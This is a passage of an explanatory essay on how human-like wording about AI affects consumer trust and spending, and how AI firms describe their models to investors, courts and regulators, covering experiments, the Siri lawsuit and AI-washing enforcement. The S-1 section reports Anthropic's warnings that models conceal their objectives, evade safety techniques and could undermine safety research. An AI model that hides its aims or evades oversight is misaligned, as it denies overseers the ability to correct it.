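That possibility matters here because a chatbot is much more like a personal assistant than a drone. For the two personal assistants, 56% of choices went to the human-like pitch, and the difference remains statistically significant even after allowing for the eight pairs we could have picked. This is probably the best experimental evidence that human-like wording could help sell a chatbot, but it concerns trust in two imaginary products that nobody could use or buy.

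### Eight pages without "think"

A pitch of under 80 words may be too short to change anyone's mind. Hou and colleagues gave people seven or eight pages to read, taken from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems. They edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

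Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They also judged how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The researchers analysed 815 people's answers using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit "some effect".

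Across the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, which was about whether AI will match human teachers. The articles on language models alone gave weak evidence of an effect on that outcome.

To check whether one reading can change people's minds about AI, Hou and colleagues had 97 of the participants read about catastrophic risks from AI instead. These readers then had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society (the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change) and less confidence in safety testing. Even this alarming text produced no clear change on the other 11 outcomes, so the experiment could detect a large shift in some opinions but might well have missed a small one.

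The two main versions made the same claims in different words, but the text about risks contained different claims. A company that says its chatbot "understands your tax return" is using a human verb, but it is also making a claim about tax returns, and that claim may be what attracts the customer.

These results are more relevant to the critics' fears about public opinion than to sales. Someone might read an advertisement, keep the same view of AI's effect on society, and subscribe anyway. Neither Inie's group nor Hou's measured what people would pay or asked whether they would buy anything.

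### "AI-powered" televisions

In six experiments published in 2024, Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu tested whether putting the term "artificial intelligence" in a product description affects people's willingness to buy. More than 1,000 American adults took part, according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that only one included the term. The group that saw the term said they were less likely to buy the television.

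The researchers found the same effect in all eight product and service categories they tested. Their analysis suggests that the term lowered "emotional trust", which lowered purchase intention. The effect was stronger for purchases people feel nervous about, such as medical devices and financial services.

It isn't entirely clear what wording "artificial intelligence" was compared with. The university refers to descriptions with and without the term, but Gursoy told *Fortune* that the choice was between "AI" and "high tech" (Rogelberg (2024), *‘Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?’*). Perhaps different experiments used different comparisons. If the alternative was "high tech", the result shows only that people preferred one promotional term to another.

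Gursoy thinks that AI threatens people's sense of what makes humans special. He also says that many people ask why they need AI in a coffee maker, which suggests a simpler explanation. Shoppers learn from the term what is inside the machine, but not how it makes better coffee. Cicek advises companies to describe features and benefits.

These findings don't transfer easily to chatbots. A television works without AI, and the AI label may make it sound needlessly complicated or intrusive. Somebody subscribing to ChatGPT already knows it is AI and presumably wants it. But the experiments show that words meant to impress can put people off. They measured intention to buy rather than actual purchases, and reactions to the label may have changed since 2024.

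### Customers who find AI magical

Impressive language may work better on some customers than on others. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were generally more inclined to use it. Yet when the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

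In one study, 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test about AI, then said whether they would prefer a human or an AI for tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. Each extra correct answer was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale, so someone who got 18 questions right would be about half a point less keen on AI than someone who got 13. Test scores accounted for roughly 10% of the variation in people's preferences. Another study measured 1,000 people's general attitudes to AI products and used a 17-question test. Each extra correct answer was associated with a drop of only 0.04 points, and scores accounted for about 0.5% of the variation.

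The less knowledgeable people were keener on AI even though, in the study of 1,000 people, they rated it as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. They also agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", and felt more awe when thinking about it. Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical when it does something that appears to need a human trait, such as a sense of humour, and that people who know how it works are less impressed. This sense of magic seems to explain only part of the pattern, since it accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of the link between knowledge and preference in the study of 1,006 Americans.

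The last study tested the idea by changing the tasks. One group considered tasks that seem to need human traits, such as writing an opinionated editorial. Another considered tasks from the same fields that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. Each extra correct answer on the 17-question test was associated with a 0.12-point lower preference for AI on the first kind of task and a 0.08-point higher preference on the second.

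Tully and colleagues conclude that companies selling to less knowledgeable customers may benefit from promoting "an aura of magic" by emphasising how their products imitate human characteristics. They warn that explaining how AI works could reduce its appeal, and add that companies shouldn't exploit people who know little about AI.

This may be right, but Tully and colleagues didn't test any advertising. Nobody in their studies read a magical or plain description of AI and then chose whether to buy. They measured what people already knew, and people with low scores may differ from the others in unmeasured ways, such as how much they enjoy novelty. To find out whether hearing that a chatbot predicts text puts customers off, somebody would have to explain this to a randomly chosen half of them. The researchers say they relied on measuring knowledge because it is hard to change meaningfully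 in a short time.

Their last study gives a reason to doubt the advice. People with average test scores, about 10 out of 17, preferred AI 1.17 points less for tasks that seem to need human traits. That gap shrinks by 0.19 points for each additional wrong answer, so it disappears only at a score of about 4. Making a task sound more human might therefore make AI less attractive to nearly everyone, though it would put off the least knowledgeable customers less than the rest. But the two groups considered different tasks, not different descriptions of one task.

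### What people pay for a machine's story

Researchers have studied what people will pay for things made by AI more closely than what they will pay for AI products. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants liked the same paintings less, and rated them as less beautiful and worth less, when they were labeled as AI-made. Other researchers have found similar effects for music and news headlines. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human.

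In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether people act on what they say about AI writing. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read the same text. Half were told that ChatGPT had written it, and the other half were led to believe that Brown had.

The story stopped just as the professor began to answer a student's email. To read the ending, participants could bid part of a 50-cent bonus, using the procedure described above, or offer up to six minutes of typing work. They then rated the story's writing, characters and originality.

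Readers who thought AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower overall, and found it less authentic and more predictable. But their bids for the ending were only 0.2 cents lower, on an average of about 18 cents, and they offered to do almost the same amount of work for it. Nearly 37% of participants said afterwards that they would pay more for human writing. Within this group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but barely changed bids.

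The experiment was too small to rule out a 7% drop in bids, which is roughly what we might expect from the label's effect on ratings. Across participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a bid about 4.8 cents higher, so a label that lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations might lower bids by about 1.3 cents. Readers halfway through a story may also be paying mainly to find out what happens, while someone choosing between two unread novels might care more about who wrote them.

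Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, used computer games and larger sums. Participants improved a simple game with the help of an AI coding agent, bid up to a dollar to play the result, or did both. Another AI model designed games without human help. Only some bidders learned which games a person had designed.

The games that AI designed alone fetched 6.8 cents more than the others when bidders didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. Bidders who hadn't been told couldn't distinguish the two kinds of game and gave both nearly the same odds of having a human designer. Those who had been told correctly remembered who designed 93% of the games, so they hadn't just overlooked the label.

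The estimate is again imprecise. The label could plausibly have raised or lowered the advantage of the AI games by about 5 cents, compared with an average bid of 37 cents for human-designed games in the first study. AI also did the coding for every game, so bidders were choosing between games made by a person with AI and games made by AI alone, and the experiment doesn't measure what people would pay to avoid AI altogether. Conlon and Schwardmann also doubt how far their results extend to markets with stars, such as books and music, where fans may care a lot about who made the work.

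Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, studied a setting closer to the chatbot market, in which 117 people bid for access to four language models without knowing which was which. People had consistent preferences about style, but they didn't bid significantly more for models whose output they found more pleasing. They also seemed to treat style and usefulness as one overall quality. The sample was far too small to detect a modest effect, and Karim compared the models' outputs rather than advertising claims about them.

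### Feeling understood by something labelled AI

AI can write text that makes people feel understood, but they feel less understood when they know that AI wrote it. This is a problem for companies that promise understanding to customers who want comfort.

*AI can help people feel heard* separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who people thought had written it. Messages from AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans did. According to USC (2024), the researchers' university, the human writers had no training in this kind of support, and recipients felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that people in that study felt equally well understood by AI and humans when the labels were accurate, so the AI label cancelled out the advantage of the AI's messages.

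The effect of labelling a reply as human or AI is well established. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) describes nine studies by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, with more than 6,000 participants. People rated the same AI-generated replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. According to the paper, the difference came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about someone or sharing their feelings. This fits the probably common belief that chatbots can identify a problem and suggest a solution but don't feel sympathy.

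Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot could have answered at once.

People's preference for human empathy isn't overwhelming, though. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine distressing events, such as finding on a visit that their father had died in his sleep. Participants then chose a reply from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were true. Across four studies, they chose humans 57% to 62% of the time. *The AI Empathy Paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, calls this a wide margin, but about two in five choices went to the AI.

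People rated the AI replies they chose more highly than the human ones. The human replies in the first two studies came from five undergraduates, but a later study that also had replies from trained crisis responders found a similar result. Since people rated only the replies they had chosen, some of the advantage may come from AI enthusiasts choosing the AI deck more often. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* nevertheless finds the same pattern in the wider research, where people often rate AI's words more highly but still prefer to hear from a human.

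If a company selling emotional support says its product "understands how you feel", it may draw attention to the very thing customers doubt. A free trial might work better, since people tend to like the replies once they read them. The woman who wants a condolence letter, by contrast, may be happy to know that a chatbot wrote it, but the letter will probably comfort her colleague less if he finds out.

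### Labels, verbs and money

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies varied different things and measured different outcomes. Human-like wording made little difference to trust or opinions, and the term "AI" put shoppers off. An AI label made people like a story less without clearly changing what they paid for it.

| Study | What differed | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
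| Inie and colleagues | Human-like or plain pitch | Chose a product to trust | Little difference overall |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like or plain articles | Gave opinions about AI | Little or no difference |
| Cicek, Gursoy and Lu | The term "artificial intelligence" | Rated their intention to buy | Lower with the term |
| Tully and colleagues | Buyer's knowledge and type of task | Rated their preference for AI | Direction depended on the task |
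| Rubin, Perry and colleagues | Supposed author of the same reply | Rated its empathy | Lower for AI |
| Abel and Johnson | Supposed author of the same story | Rated it and bid for the ending | Lower ratings, similar bids |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Whether bidders knew who designed a game | Bid to play it | No clear difference |

A label identifying a message's author gives people new information. If they care whether a person felt something while writing to them, learning that a chatbot wrote the message is a reason to value it less. Changing "predicts" to "understands" gives them much less new information, particularly if they already know that the product is AI and roughly what such products do. This would explain why authorship labels had clearer effects than the choice of verb.

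Framing seems to affect what people pay less than it affects their ratings. People can express their opinion of AI when they rate a story's authenticity, but their bids for the ending depend mostly on how much they want to know what the professor does. The shoppers who turned against the "AI" television only marked a scale, and some might still have bought it if it had the best picture in the shop. But the experiments that used money tested labels rather than verbs and involved small sums, so we can't conclude that wording has no effect on a $20 subscription.

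An average near zero could also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. If people who know little about AI bid 10% more for a chatbot that "understands", and an equal number of experts with similar budgets bid 10% less, the average would stay the same. A company that could show each group a different advertisement would still gain. Inie and colleagues looked for such differences and found none by gender, education or computer knowledge. Personal trust did vary with age, mostly because people aged 61 to 65 preferred the human-like pitches, but with so many comparisons this may be chance. Participants also rated their own computer knowledge, which is a different measure from Tully's test.

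The evidence makes a large general effect of human-like wording unlikely, but a small one is quite possible, especially for assistants. Wording may matter more to people who have never used a chatbot, because those who have can judge from experience, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Why revenue can't settle the question

AI companies' revenues have grown very quickly while their advertising has promised understanding and creativity. That growth could come from the advertising, from the products being useful, or from both.

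Revenue growth alone doesn't show whether a slogan made people more willing to buy. Suppose a company adopts the slogan "It understands you" in January, and its revenue triples by December. During the same year, it also releases two better models, adds a coding tool, cuts its prices and signs contracts with large employers. We would need to know what the company would have earned with a plainer slogan and everything else unchanged. We can't learn this from its competitors, because they sell different models and mostly describe them in similar language. Sales may also help spread the slogans, because successful companies can afford more advertising.

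Better sales data would help, but sign-ups alone can overstate how much an advertisement adds to revenue. Suppose the company shows each of two advertisements to 100,000 people and charges $20 a month. The one that promises understanding brings in 5,000 subscribers, 25% more than the 4,000 from the plain one. But if disappointed customers leave after a month and 2,500 remain in each group, the advertisement promising understanding earns $650,000 over the year and the plain one earns $630,000, a difference of only about 3%.

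If everyone stays instead, the first advertisement earns $1.2 million and the second $960,000. The wording then brings in an extra $240,000, but only because the extra customers found the product useful enough to keep paying. As with ChatGPT's early success, we can't sensibly divide the credit between the wording and the product. Renewals are at least better evidence of usefulness than sign-ups, although some people forget to cancel.

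## What companies tell investors, courts and regulators

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed an S-1, the document in which US law requires a company to describe its product to investors before it first offers shares to the public. Anthropic could use the filing to praise its models, but it also had strong legal reasons to mention what could go wrong.

### One company, four audiences

On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes itself as "working to build reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a bolder line from the founders' letter to prospective shareholders: "To build AI is to harness cognition itself".

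In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company warns that its ability to measure the models' alignment, meaning how closely they follow their developers' intended aims, "may decline as a result".

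People who use Claude accept a much plainer warning. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude's outputs "may contain material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate", in a record last updated in May 2026. It also quotes a similar line from OpenAI's privacy policy, which tells users not to rely on "the factual accuracy of output from our models".

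| Audience | What Anthropic tells them | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to its website | It is working to build reliable systems | What the company is trying to do |
| Claude's users | Answers may be wrong even when they look right | Whether to check the work |
| Readers of the founders' letter | Building AI harnesses cognition | Why the company might become valuable |
| Readers of the risk factors | Models may act harmfully and hide their aims | How they could lose their money |

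These descriptions are mostly compatible. A model can answer nearly every tax question correctly and still get some wrong, so Anthropic can recommend Claude and warn about errors without contradicting itself. It would be a contradiction to encourage customers to rely on a model for something and then tell them in the contract not to. OpenAI comes close to doing this, because it said users could "trust" GPT-5.5 with messy tasks, and few of those tasks will go well if the facts are wrong.

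OpenAI also promises understanding in its advertising but describes prediction in its privacy policy. There it has long introduced its accuracy warning by explaining that ChatGPT predicts the words most likely to come next, and that these may not be the most accurate ones. OpenAI makes business customers "solely responsible" for checking whether output is accurate enough for their purposes. It also has them acknowledge that output "may not be unique", which probably matters to an advertising agency that bought the product for original slogans.

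The warnings in Anthropic's filing also use human-like language, so the filing doesn't follow the same pattern. A system that conceals its objectives sounds more like a person than one that understands a request. Such a warning may even appeal to some investors.

The filing also presents some facts as both attractions and dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the core business plan as having AI improve AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it can't. In the risk factors, Anthropic says its models already write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work.

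Anthropic's risk factors are unusually long, at about 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. If a company leaves something important out of an S-1, people who buy the shares can sue without proving that it meant to deceive them. This gives lawyers a strong reason to add warnings, so the length isn't necessarily a sign of candour. The front page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on its accuracy, and the company was still revising the text on 17 November, when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

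Readers disagree about whether Anthropic went too far or not far enough. Nolan calls the risk factors perhaps the wildest any company has disclosed before going public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. Both could be right, because Nolan is comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz is comparing the filing with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

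### Learning, guessing and speaking in court

In a copyright case, an AI company benefits if the court thinks of its model as learning, because people are free to learn from books. If the company is sued for defamation, it benefits if everyone knows that the model makes things up.

In the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, an exception to copyright. He wrote that the models had trained on books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", and compared the authors' worry about competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. According to Alsup, the authors had also compared training a model to teaching a person to read and write, but thought the comparison supported their case.

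Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt", because teaching children to write doesn't give other people a tool for quickly producing countless competing books. But he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs hadn't produced enough evidence that its models harmed their sales.

The two judges therefore reached the same result despite disagreeing about the comparison, which suggests that the word "learning" mattered less than it might seem. The authors didn't claim that Claude gave users copies of their books, and this helped Anthropic more than the comparison did. The comparison also didn't excuse the more than seven million pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded for its library. Alsup refused to treat the pirated library as fair use, and Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

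In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its summary included a made-up accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI's terms warned of errors arising from "the probabilistic nature of machine learning". ChatGPT had also responded that it couldn't open the link the journalist gave it, and he established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown negligence or any loss.

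This ruling depends heavily on the fact that the journalist didn't believe the answer and never published it. Walters would have had a much better case if a bank clerk had believed something similar and refused him a loan. The more a company advertises its model as trustworthy, the harder it will be for the company to argue that no reasonable person would trust it.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, died by suicide. The company argued that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead, writing that the defendants hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

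Conway said only that she wasn't prepared to call the output speech at that stage, so that phrase isn't a ruling on whether language models mean anything. She also let Garcia pursue claims that the app was a defective product. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review her reasoning in this case.

A company could make both OpenAI's argument and Character Technologies' without contradicting itself. A novel, for example, is speech, even though no sensible reader takes it as a report of the facts.

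### What Siri understood

Advertising law deals with words like "understands" by distinguishing factual claims from puffery, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable buyer to rely on. Calling a coffee "the best in town" is puffery, but a company can be liable for the false factual claim that its coffee "contains no caffeine".

The best test of where "understands" falls involves Siri, the voice assistant Apple introduced in October 2011 as the main attraction of the iPhone 4S. The phone started at $199, and the previous model at $99. Apple promised on its website that Siri "understands what you say and knows what you mean", and an executive called this ability to understand "the breakthrough". In the television commercials, people asked Siri for directions, restaurants and guitar chords, and it answered at once.

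Four buyers sued, saying they had paid extra for an assistant, Siri, that often didn't work. One asked how to play an A chord, a question a guitarist asks in a commercial, and Siri offered to search the web for "how do you plan a quart". Another asked when St Patrick's Day was, and Siri replied that it didn't understand.

In 2013, Judge Claudia Wilken of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* but let the buyers revise it. In that first order, she classed "amazing" and "impressive" as puffery, but held that Apple's portrayals of how Siri worked could support a claim if the buyers explained exactly what was false about them. She also held that labelling Siri a "beta", or unfinished, product was not sufficient grounds for dismissal. The commercials didn't mention the label, and on the website it was often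 in small type at the bottom of the page. If a chatbot's warning about errors appears in its terms of use but not in its advertisements, it might face the same objection.

Wilken also dismissed the revised complaint, this time for good, in *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014). She now classed "intelligent" and "understands what you mean" as puffery, and said that she had already ruled on such statements. But her first order's discussion of puffery hadn't mentioned "understands", and the buyers had said then that their case rested on how Siri was supposed to function. So the most relevant ruling on the word "understands" came with very little explanation.

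The buyers' bigger problem was that they wouldn't say how often they had expected Siri to work. They said that it failed to work "on a consistent basis", but Wilken had asked at a hearing whether 90% would be good enough, or 50%, and they never answered. She added that reasonable buyers know a commercial is unlikely to show a product's failures.

The buyers had a partial answer. A Huffington Post blogger had repeated the seven commands from one Apple commercial, and only two worked the first time. Seven attempts are too few to estimate Siri's success rate closely, since any rate from about 4% to 71% could plausibly produce that result. If the buyers had tried 100 commands from Apple's commercials and 29 had worked, they could have told the court that Siri's success rate on such commands was probably between 20% and 39%. They would still have had to argue that viewers expected a higher rate,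 but that wouldn't have been difficult.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of *In re: iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* in 2016 by two votes to one. The majority relied on the undefined word "consistent" and didn't rule on puffery. The decision isn't a binding precedent. Judge Barry Silverman dissented, calling the argument that Apple had never promised consistency "baloney". He pointed out that no refrigerator commercial promises to keep food cold *consistently*, but everyone understands that a refrigerator should. According to Truth in Advertising, a consumer group that followed the case, the court refused in May 2016 to rehear it.

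Silverman's point is persuasive about the demonstrations. Someone who watches Siri find guitar chords learns something specific about the phone, even if nobody mentions a percentage. But people expect an assistant that interprets speech to make some mistakes, unlike a refrigerator, which either keeps milk cold or doesn't. How many they expect is a question of fact, and the court could have let both sides present evidence on it.

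### "Understands", "creative" and "98% accurate"

Under the approach in the Siri case, a court would probably treat "our model understands you" as puffery if it stood alone. The claim can become factual when the company ties "understands" to a specific task. Apple said in a press release that when someone asks "Will I need an umbrella this weekend?", Siri "understands you are looking for a weather forecast". If Siri had always answered that question with something other than a forecast, the buyers would have had a much stronger case.

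Calling AI "creative" is probably even safer for the seller, because people disagree so much about what counts as creative. The claim might become factual if the seller said "no two customers will ever receive the same logo", which a customer could disprove by finding another customer with the same one.

A stated accuracy rate is a factual claim, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has challenged one. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the tool had been built to work on academic writing and that independent tests had put its accuracy on general text at 53%, little better than chance. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

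A company therefore takes a smaller legal risk by saying that its tool "understands writing" than by publishing a success rate, although the rate is much more useful to a buyer. The puffery rule is based on the assumption that buyers don't rely on vague praise. The consumer experiments on human-like wording partly support this, since the wording made little difference on average. But the rule's standard is the reasonable buyer, so it gives little protection to someone who knows little about AI and takes "understands" literally.

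### What regulators have punished

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about the use or abilities of AI in a product or company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, brought its first two AI-washing cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said that it used AI to analyse its clients' data and pick investments. In 2021 it admitted to SEC examiners that it hadn't used the data or built an algorithm to use it, but it kept making similar claims. Together the two firms paid $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

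| Company | Claim | What the regulator alleged or found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI used clients' data to choose investments | It hadn't built the system | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | It couldn't support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto | AI took drive-through orders without staff | People had to help with most orders | Order without a fine |
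| Nate | AI completed online purchases | Overseas workers did it by hand | Fraud charges against its founder |
| DoNotPay | "World's first robot lawyer" | It hadn't tested the service against human lawyers | $193,000 payment |
| Workado | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text | Must have evidence for future claims |

The SEC brought the first four cases and the FTC the other two. In most of them, the regulator asked whether the AI existed, who was really doing the work, or how well the product performed. None of the six required a decision on whether software can think.

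DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" is the most human-like of these descriptions, and it got the company into trouble because it is a job title. People know roughly what lawyers do and how well they are supposed to do it, so the FTC could treat the phrase as a claim about performance and ask for tests to support it. Companies that sell an "AI software engineer" or an "AI receptionist" are taking a similar risk. A claim that a product "understands the law" is harder for a regulator to measure.

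The FTC has since become more cautious about accusing AI companies of giving customers the means to deceive people. It made that accusation against Rytr, a writing assistant, in 2024 because Rytr's review generator could produce detailed product reviews that had little to do with what the customer had typed in. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing obstacles to AI and saying that the original complaint hadn't met the legal requirements. The FTC had never accused Rytr of exaggerating what its AI could do, so the reversal doesn't make it safer to advertise a false accuracy rate.

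The advertising industry also polices itself, with less force. In April 2025, the National Advertising Division, which reviews American advertising, recommended that Apple change or drop the words "Available Now" from its promotion of Apple Intelligence because some of the advertised features, including improvements to Siri, hadn't been released.

In June 2025, the same body looked at Microsoft's claims that up to 75% of Copilot users said they were more productive. It found that the survey showed how productive people felt, which wasn't enough to support a claim about productivity itself. People can enjoy working with an assistant that seems to understand them without getting more done. Either company can ignore the division's recommendations, but the division may then refer the matter to regulators.

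### What the letters "AI" are worth to investors

The fines are small compared with what an AI label might bring in. Nate raised more than $42 million from investors, over a hundred times what Delphia and Global Predictions paid in fines combined. But Nate's founder had also made detailed claims to investors about what the software could do, so we can't attribute the money to the label alone.

A 2019 report by MMC Ventures, a British investment firm, is the most quoted evidence that the AI label helps companies raise money. MMC examined 2,830 European start-ups that others had classed as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to what about 40% of them sold. It also reported that AI start-ups attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other software companies.

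Those two figures don't show that investors put in more money because of the AI label. Start-ups that use AI may need more money, work in more promising markets or have better-known founders. Many of the misclassified companies hadn't called themselves AI companies; other websites had classified them that way. A fair test would compare similar start-ups that differed only in the label.

In a study published in 2001, Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau examined 95 companies that changed their names to something related to the internet during the dot-com boom. The companies' shares rose about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement, and those with little internet business gained about as much as the others. A name change adds no customers or products, although investors may take it as a sign of what the managers plan to do next.

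Investors could react to "AI" the same way during a boom, but probably not always. After the dot-com crash, shares also rose when companies removed the internet from their names. The 74% figure also doesn't apply to a company like Anthropic, which has always been an AI company, so nobody reading its S-1 would learn that from the word "cognition".

### Verbs in laws and contracts

Governments have less reason than advertisers to describe AI in human terms. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that human-like verbs weaken laws, mainly by making it less clear who is responsible and leaving unspecified what a system has to do.

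A law that refers to cases where "AI makes a decision" can obscure who made the decision. A model may give a job applicant a score of 43, but the employer chose the model, set the pass mark at 50 and decided to reject everyone below it. Brookings wants lawmakers to write that systems "score", "rank" or "classify", and to keep "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal effects. It also wants laws to name the developer, the contractor and the agency using the system, instead of saying that "AI verifies identity".

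In a law about AI, naming the responsible company probably matters more than the choice of verb. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in making one. Brookings dislikes that wording, but the law also placed duties on the companies that develop and deploy such systems, so an employer couldn't easily have blamed the software. A law that avoided "decide" but didn't mention the employer would be much weaker.

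The recommended verbs could leave a gap in a law. Suppose a law applies only to systems that score or rank applicants, and a company uses an agent that reads each application and sends out the rejections. The company might argue that the law doesn't apply because the agent never scored or ranked anyone. A lawmaker could avoid this by regulating any automated process that leads to a rejection, however the software works, and making the employer answerable for it.

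The argument is stronger for procurement, where a government has to specify what it is buying. Brookings gives the example of a contract for a system that can "see an apple" and says the buyer should instead define the image conditions, required performance and tolerable error.

Suppose a city wants software to sort its tenants' repair requests. If the contract requires the software to "understand tenants' requests", the city and the supplier can argue for years about whether it does. Requiring it to send at least 95% of 1,000 past requests to the right team would be much better, but not enough. If 20 of those requests report gas leaks, the software could send all 20 to the plumbers, get everything else right and score 98%. The city needs a separate limit on misdirected gas leak reports, and it has to say who will watch for them when the software fails.

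The city can follow this advice whether or not it agrees with Brookings that AI systems have no understanding or intent, just as reporters can follow the Associated Press's guidance whatever their view on that question.
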